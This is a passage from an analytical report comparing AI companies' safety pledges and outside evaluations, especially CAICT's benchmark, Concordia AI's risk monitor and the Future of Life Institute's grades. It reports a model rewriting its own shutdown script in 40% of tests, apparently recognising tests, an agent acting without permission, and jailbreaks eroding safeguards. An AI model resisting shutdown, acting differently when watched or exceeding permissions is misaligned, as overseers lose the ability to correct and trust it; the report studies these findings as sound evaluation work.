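Some of the four companies that backed away from their promise to pause made it depend on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Revising a promise does not automatically breach the Seoul Commitments, but signatories promised to hold back any model above the threshold, with no exception for cases where a rival is about to release one.

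Z.ai broke the promise that was easiest to keep, while the four American companies kept it but loosened the one that could burden them the most. The American companies' retreat is arguably more serious because they have some of the most capable models. Outsiders could see that retreat only because the companies had published their earlier positions. Z.ai never announced a threshold, so outsiders could not tell if it had lowered one.

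Some Western disclosures are no better than the ones CAICT collected. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) studied an earlier set of American pledges and concluded that companies should proactively disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form others can verify. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of American developers, announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information about threats and dangerous capabilities. It did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had covered, so its announcement was about as hard to check as CAICT's 43 practices.

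A reporting scheme that the G7 countries started in February 2025 has a better format. Developers fill in a long questionnaire on risk assessment, security and incidents, and the OECD publishes each company's answers in full. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part, but Meta, xAI, Mistral and Chinese companies did not. CAICT already collects answers from its signatories and could publish them company by company in the same way.

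Z.ai's answers about contact with the authorities compare well with OpenAI's. Z.ai reported round-the-clock contacts with government agencies, while OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The difference may be smaller in practice because California law now requires large developers to report critical incidents within 15 days.

Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if the leading companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and on terms that everyone can verify. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, went further by signing the October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. He was the only head of the nine companies in the index to sign it. But Z.ai has not published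 the point at which it would stop, which would make it hard for the company to join a verifiable pause.

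## What outside tests and ratings found

Z.ai's emergency measures, DeepSeek's internal tests and the practices CAICT collected are known mainly from the companies' own accounts. Outsiders can check on the companies by testing how their models behave or by rating their policies, disclosures and conduct. The results can easily differ, because a company with no published policy may still have trained a model that refuses most dangerous requests.

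### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The first version covered the content models produce, their resistance to attacks such as hidden instructions, and the safety of applications. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, reviewed three Chinese safety evaluations in 2025 and found that CAICT's stood out for its regular updates, partly because CAICT recruits companies through the AIIA.

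The results CAICT published in 2025 covered much less than the benchmark did. According to Concordia AI, they covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. Ding at first overlooked the coding tests and concluded that the benchmark had shrunk and that much of it was about hallucinations, but corrected this in March 2026.

The coding tests deserve attention because they concern cyberattacks, one of the severe risks. CAICT tested 15 open models, of which nine came from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Z.ai's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Issue #24 of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, gives the main results:

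- **Writing code from a description:** people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes.
- **Advanced attacks on the safeguards:** the models refused less than 40% of the time.
- **Rewriting existing code for a malicious purpose:** the models resisted 53.7% of the time.

CAICT published the ratings without saying which model received which. Eleven of the 15 models were rated medium or high risk, and only six of the 15 came from Z.ai and DeepSeek, so at least five of the eleven were Alibaba's. Z.ai could have made all four of the safest models or none of them, and a customer choosing a coding model could not tell which two were the most dangerous.

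CAICT sometimes names the models it tests. With Ant Group, it tested DeepSeek's R1 and found content in sensitive categories in 6% of the model's reasoning processes, the text it writes out before an answer. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". It also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it.

In the same November 2025 report, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over AGI a "medium-low priority" because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near future. It did not discuss biological or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about their importance. CAICT also acknowledged that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign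 ones pay more attention to frontier risks.

Less than three months later, on 10 February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark. It added tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests for agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance.

The new categories are a considerable change on paper, but CAICT's first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. They rarely produced harmful content, though many could not reliably refuse malicious tasks. For June and July, CAICT invited companies to register for tests of coding models, AI smartphones and development platforms, among other things. Concordia AI noted that the announced categories covered only part of version 2.0, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test for all the frontier risks and publish the results.

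CAICT has an interest in how these tests turn out. It runs the secretariat of the alliance behind the 2024 pledge, which Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had all signed before CAICT published their coding results. A very bad result for a named signatory would reflect badly on the pledge as well as the company. CAICT also needs companies to register for its tests, and they may be less willing to register if it might publish a failing grade under their name. Still, it published poor results for models from three signatories, so it does not simply protect them.

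### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI, which researches AI safety and advises organisations on it, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it was the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It tracks the risks of models from 15 developers worldwide in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

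Concordia AI tests both what a model can do, such as whether it can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and how safely it behaves, such as how often it refuses harmful questions about biology. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score. The platform's Risk Index appears to combine them, rising with capability and falling with safety. A developer could therefore improve its safeguards and still see its index go up if the new model was much more capable than the old one.

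In the year before the launch, the highest index rose in every field, from 17% in chemistry to 50% in loss of control. The Chinese models did not all move in the same direction:

- **DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax** had early peaks in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, followed by declines.
- **Tencent's Hunyuan** rose steeply in biology.

OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had a consistently low index in all four fields. Only these two families, and none of the Chinese ones, always scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of 31 "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

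In its report on the first quarter, released on 29 May 2026, Concordia AI found that the trends had diverged, with safeguards against misuse improving and safety against loss of control stagnating. One possible reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse a question about poisons and can easily check whether it does, while loss of control is harder to test. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, and in its first report 30% of models scored below 50 out of 100 on honesty.

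On 12 August Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increases a year earlier were 17% to 50%. A change of method could explain part of the jump, because Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. The report came out two days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so it probably did not include that model.

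### A test that DeepSeek paid for

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the most detailed figures for any single Chinese model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, although the AIIA pledge did not oblige it to use outside testers. The assessment is much better evidence of DeepSeek's interest in severe risks than the account of its internal tests, which came from a single unnamed source.

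Concordia AI tested the new DeepSeek model for risks in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the results with those of the model's predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and of GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model had less dangerous capabilities than the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It scored higher than human experts on some biology tests and could make laboratory problems easier to solve.

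The model's safeguards were weaker than this might suggest. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails, which are extra protections around the model, restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. But someone who downloads an open model can run it without them.

In the loss-of-control test, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI also found that the model often seemed to recognise this kind of scenario as a test, so it might behave differently in real use, for better or worse. The 40% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the model would resist real attempts to turn it off, but the drop to 12% is still a good reason to use the guardrails.

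DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for the tests, which raises a question about their independence. Concordia AI says that the fee did not depend on the outcome and that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. These are good terms, but Concordia AI also sells advice on AI safety and wants more Chinese developers to order such tests, so it has a reason not to deter them. The shutdown result counts in favour of Concordia AI's independence, since a company is unlikely to choose that figure for its own publicity.

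### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six fields, using evidence up to 3 June. The experts graded only the fields they knew well and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each field, then averaged the fields to get each company's overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

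| Field | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic (highest overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| **Overall score** | **0.88** | **0.87** | **0.47** | **2.66** |

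Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba is not meaningful. Converting the letters in the table back into numbers would put Alibaba ahead, by 0.68 to 0.57, because different expert averages can receive the same letter. DeepSeek's failing grade is more meaningful, but xAI also failed and Mistral came last with 0.33, so poor safety practice is not confined to China.

The Chinese companies did best in the "Current harms" category. Z.ai and Alibaba scored above Meta (D-) and just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind (both C). Four of the category's nine indicators are sets of safety tests on models, so the grade depends partly on how the models behave. Reviewers found Alibaba's results stronger than expected and credited the company for how it handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

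These grades make sense given what Chinese law demands. A company that must show the CAC that its chatbot refuses thousands of questions gets a lot of practice at training refusals, and some of that skill should carry over to general safety tests. Still, one reviewer thought passing such tests showed little more than "basic functionality".

"Existential safety" covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities, and research on how to do so. All three Chinese companies got an F, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral, and no company got more than a D+. Anthropic also scored much lower here than on current harms. Grades therefore fall from present to future risks across the whole industry, though the Chinese companies have lower grades to begin with.

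### Z.ai's answers and the grade for governance

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, which probably helped its rating. Reviewers called it more transparent than its Chinese peers and praised the arrangements for incidents it described in its answers. The institute could not verify those answers, and it generally assumes that official company reports are truthful.

Z.ai got a poor grade for risk assessment despite its answers. In its previous edition, the institute had noted that Z.ai was sharing more about how it assessed risks, but in 2026 it found no details of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. Z.ai had published a score of 43.2% for its GLM-5 model on the hacking test CyberGym, but the institute did not count this as risk assessment because Z.ai had presented it as a measure of ability. In August GLM-5.3 almost doubled that score, and Z.ai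 treated the model's hacking skills as a reason for delay, so scores that a company publishes to attract customers can also be useful warning signs.

The governance grade is a poor measure of ethics committees. Three of its four indicators are about whistleblowing, as were 16 of the 35 survey questions. The fourth covers whether the company's legal structure puts safety before profit. A committee that must approve every new model, such as the one in Z.ai's ESG report, hardly fits any of them. The institute told Z.ai that it had "no clear governance structure", although the ESG report describes two committees and the board's role in some detail.

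The grades within this field are also hard to explain. Alibaba got a D- even though reviewers mentioned retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault, while Z.ai and DeepSeek got an F with no reported incidents of this kind. Some reviewers thought there was "not much to evaluate" at those two companies, while others noted the lack of incidents. The F therefore seems to mostly reflect missing information.

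The institute's own interests show in its choice of indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Someone who thinks such risks are remote would have chosen other indicators, and the Chinese companies would probably have scored better on them. However, the outside reviewers gave the grades, and one of them, Yi Zeng, leads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

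### Were the Chinese companies passive?

The institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word: to publish a safety framework and explain their governance, to set up a whistleblower policy, and to "move beyond passive deference to regulation". According to the index, leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety.

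The index may favor American companies because it rewards voluntary publication, which is common among them, while Chinese companies have legal duties that they may not advertise. To help with this, the institute gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each field, covering binding rules as well as standards and drafts, but it admitted that a fair comparison was difficult. It also wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment, so the reviewers seem to have given those companies some credit for the law.

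The letter grades in the table suggest that a preference for published policies is not the main reason for the Chinese companies' low scores. Safety frameworks and information sharing are the two fields that depend most directly on what a company publishes, yet leaving them out lowers the companies' averages. Z.ai's falls from 0.57 to 0.43, Alibaba's from 0.68 to 0.60 and DeepSeek's from 0.23 to 0.18. This is only a rough check of the objection, because the other four fields also rely on public evidence to some extent.

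The institute also found no binding national rule in China that explicitly dealt with frontier risks or set out how companies should assess them. A draft standard in Shanghai came closest. It lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as possible dangers, but requires tests only of whether a model can help with cyberattacks. It would not require a company to test its model's knowledge of pathogens.

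The objection is stronger for ethics review. The index's overview of binding national rules lists laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and rules on algorithms, labelling and human-like chatbots, but not the 2023 or 2026 Measures. Reviewers who relied on the overview could easily have missed a legal duty that directly affects how a company governs its AI work.

"Complete passivity" is also too harsh a description of Z.ai, which received credit in the same index for some proactive safety research built into its products. Alibaba has a safety strategy involving both the Qwen team and the group's security team. Since June, Z.ai has delayed GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek has paid for an outside test, though the rules the institute described required neither step. The charge is fairer if limited to plans for controlling systems far more capable than today's. Z.ai has not published its plan,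 and the reviewers found little sign of one at Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### What a model's score says about a committee or a pledge

The testers examined models, not the companies' internal procedures. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was substantially safer than its predecessor. DeepSeek must have made changes that improved safety, but the score doesn't show whether they came from a safety team, an ethics committee or, for example, a few engineers who improved the training data.

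Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai released coding models that gave beginners working attack code in about a third of attempts. Whoever approved those releases either did not know about the problem or accepted it. For any model released after December 2024, the developer had already pledged to red-team it first, so the result raises doubts about how thorough the red-teaming was. It does not prove a breach, because the pledge sets no threshold that a model must meet and some of the 15 models may be older than the pledge.

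Comparisons between companies so far offer little evidence on whether safety pledges make models safer. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model with guardrails was at least as safe as the comparable open models it tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, even though Z.ai signed both the Seoul and AIIA pledges and DeepSeek signed only the AIIA one. With only three models, differences in training, money or timing could easily hide any effect of the pledges.

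The same caution applies to published principles. Tencent was among the first Chinese companies to write about superintelligence. Its Hunyuan models later showed a steep rise in biological risk, though this may only mean that they became better at biology.

These scores don't measure the work of most ethics committees. A test of hacking skills cannot show whether SenseTime should sell a camera system to a particular police force, or whether Megvii listens to whistleblowers. Z.ai's committee is an exception because it approves the models themselves. If CAICT named its two high-risk coding models and one was Z.ai's, outsiders could ask the committee what it knew about the model when it approved it.
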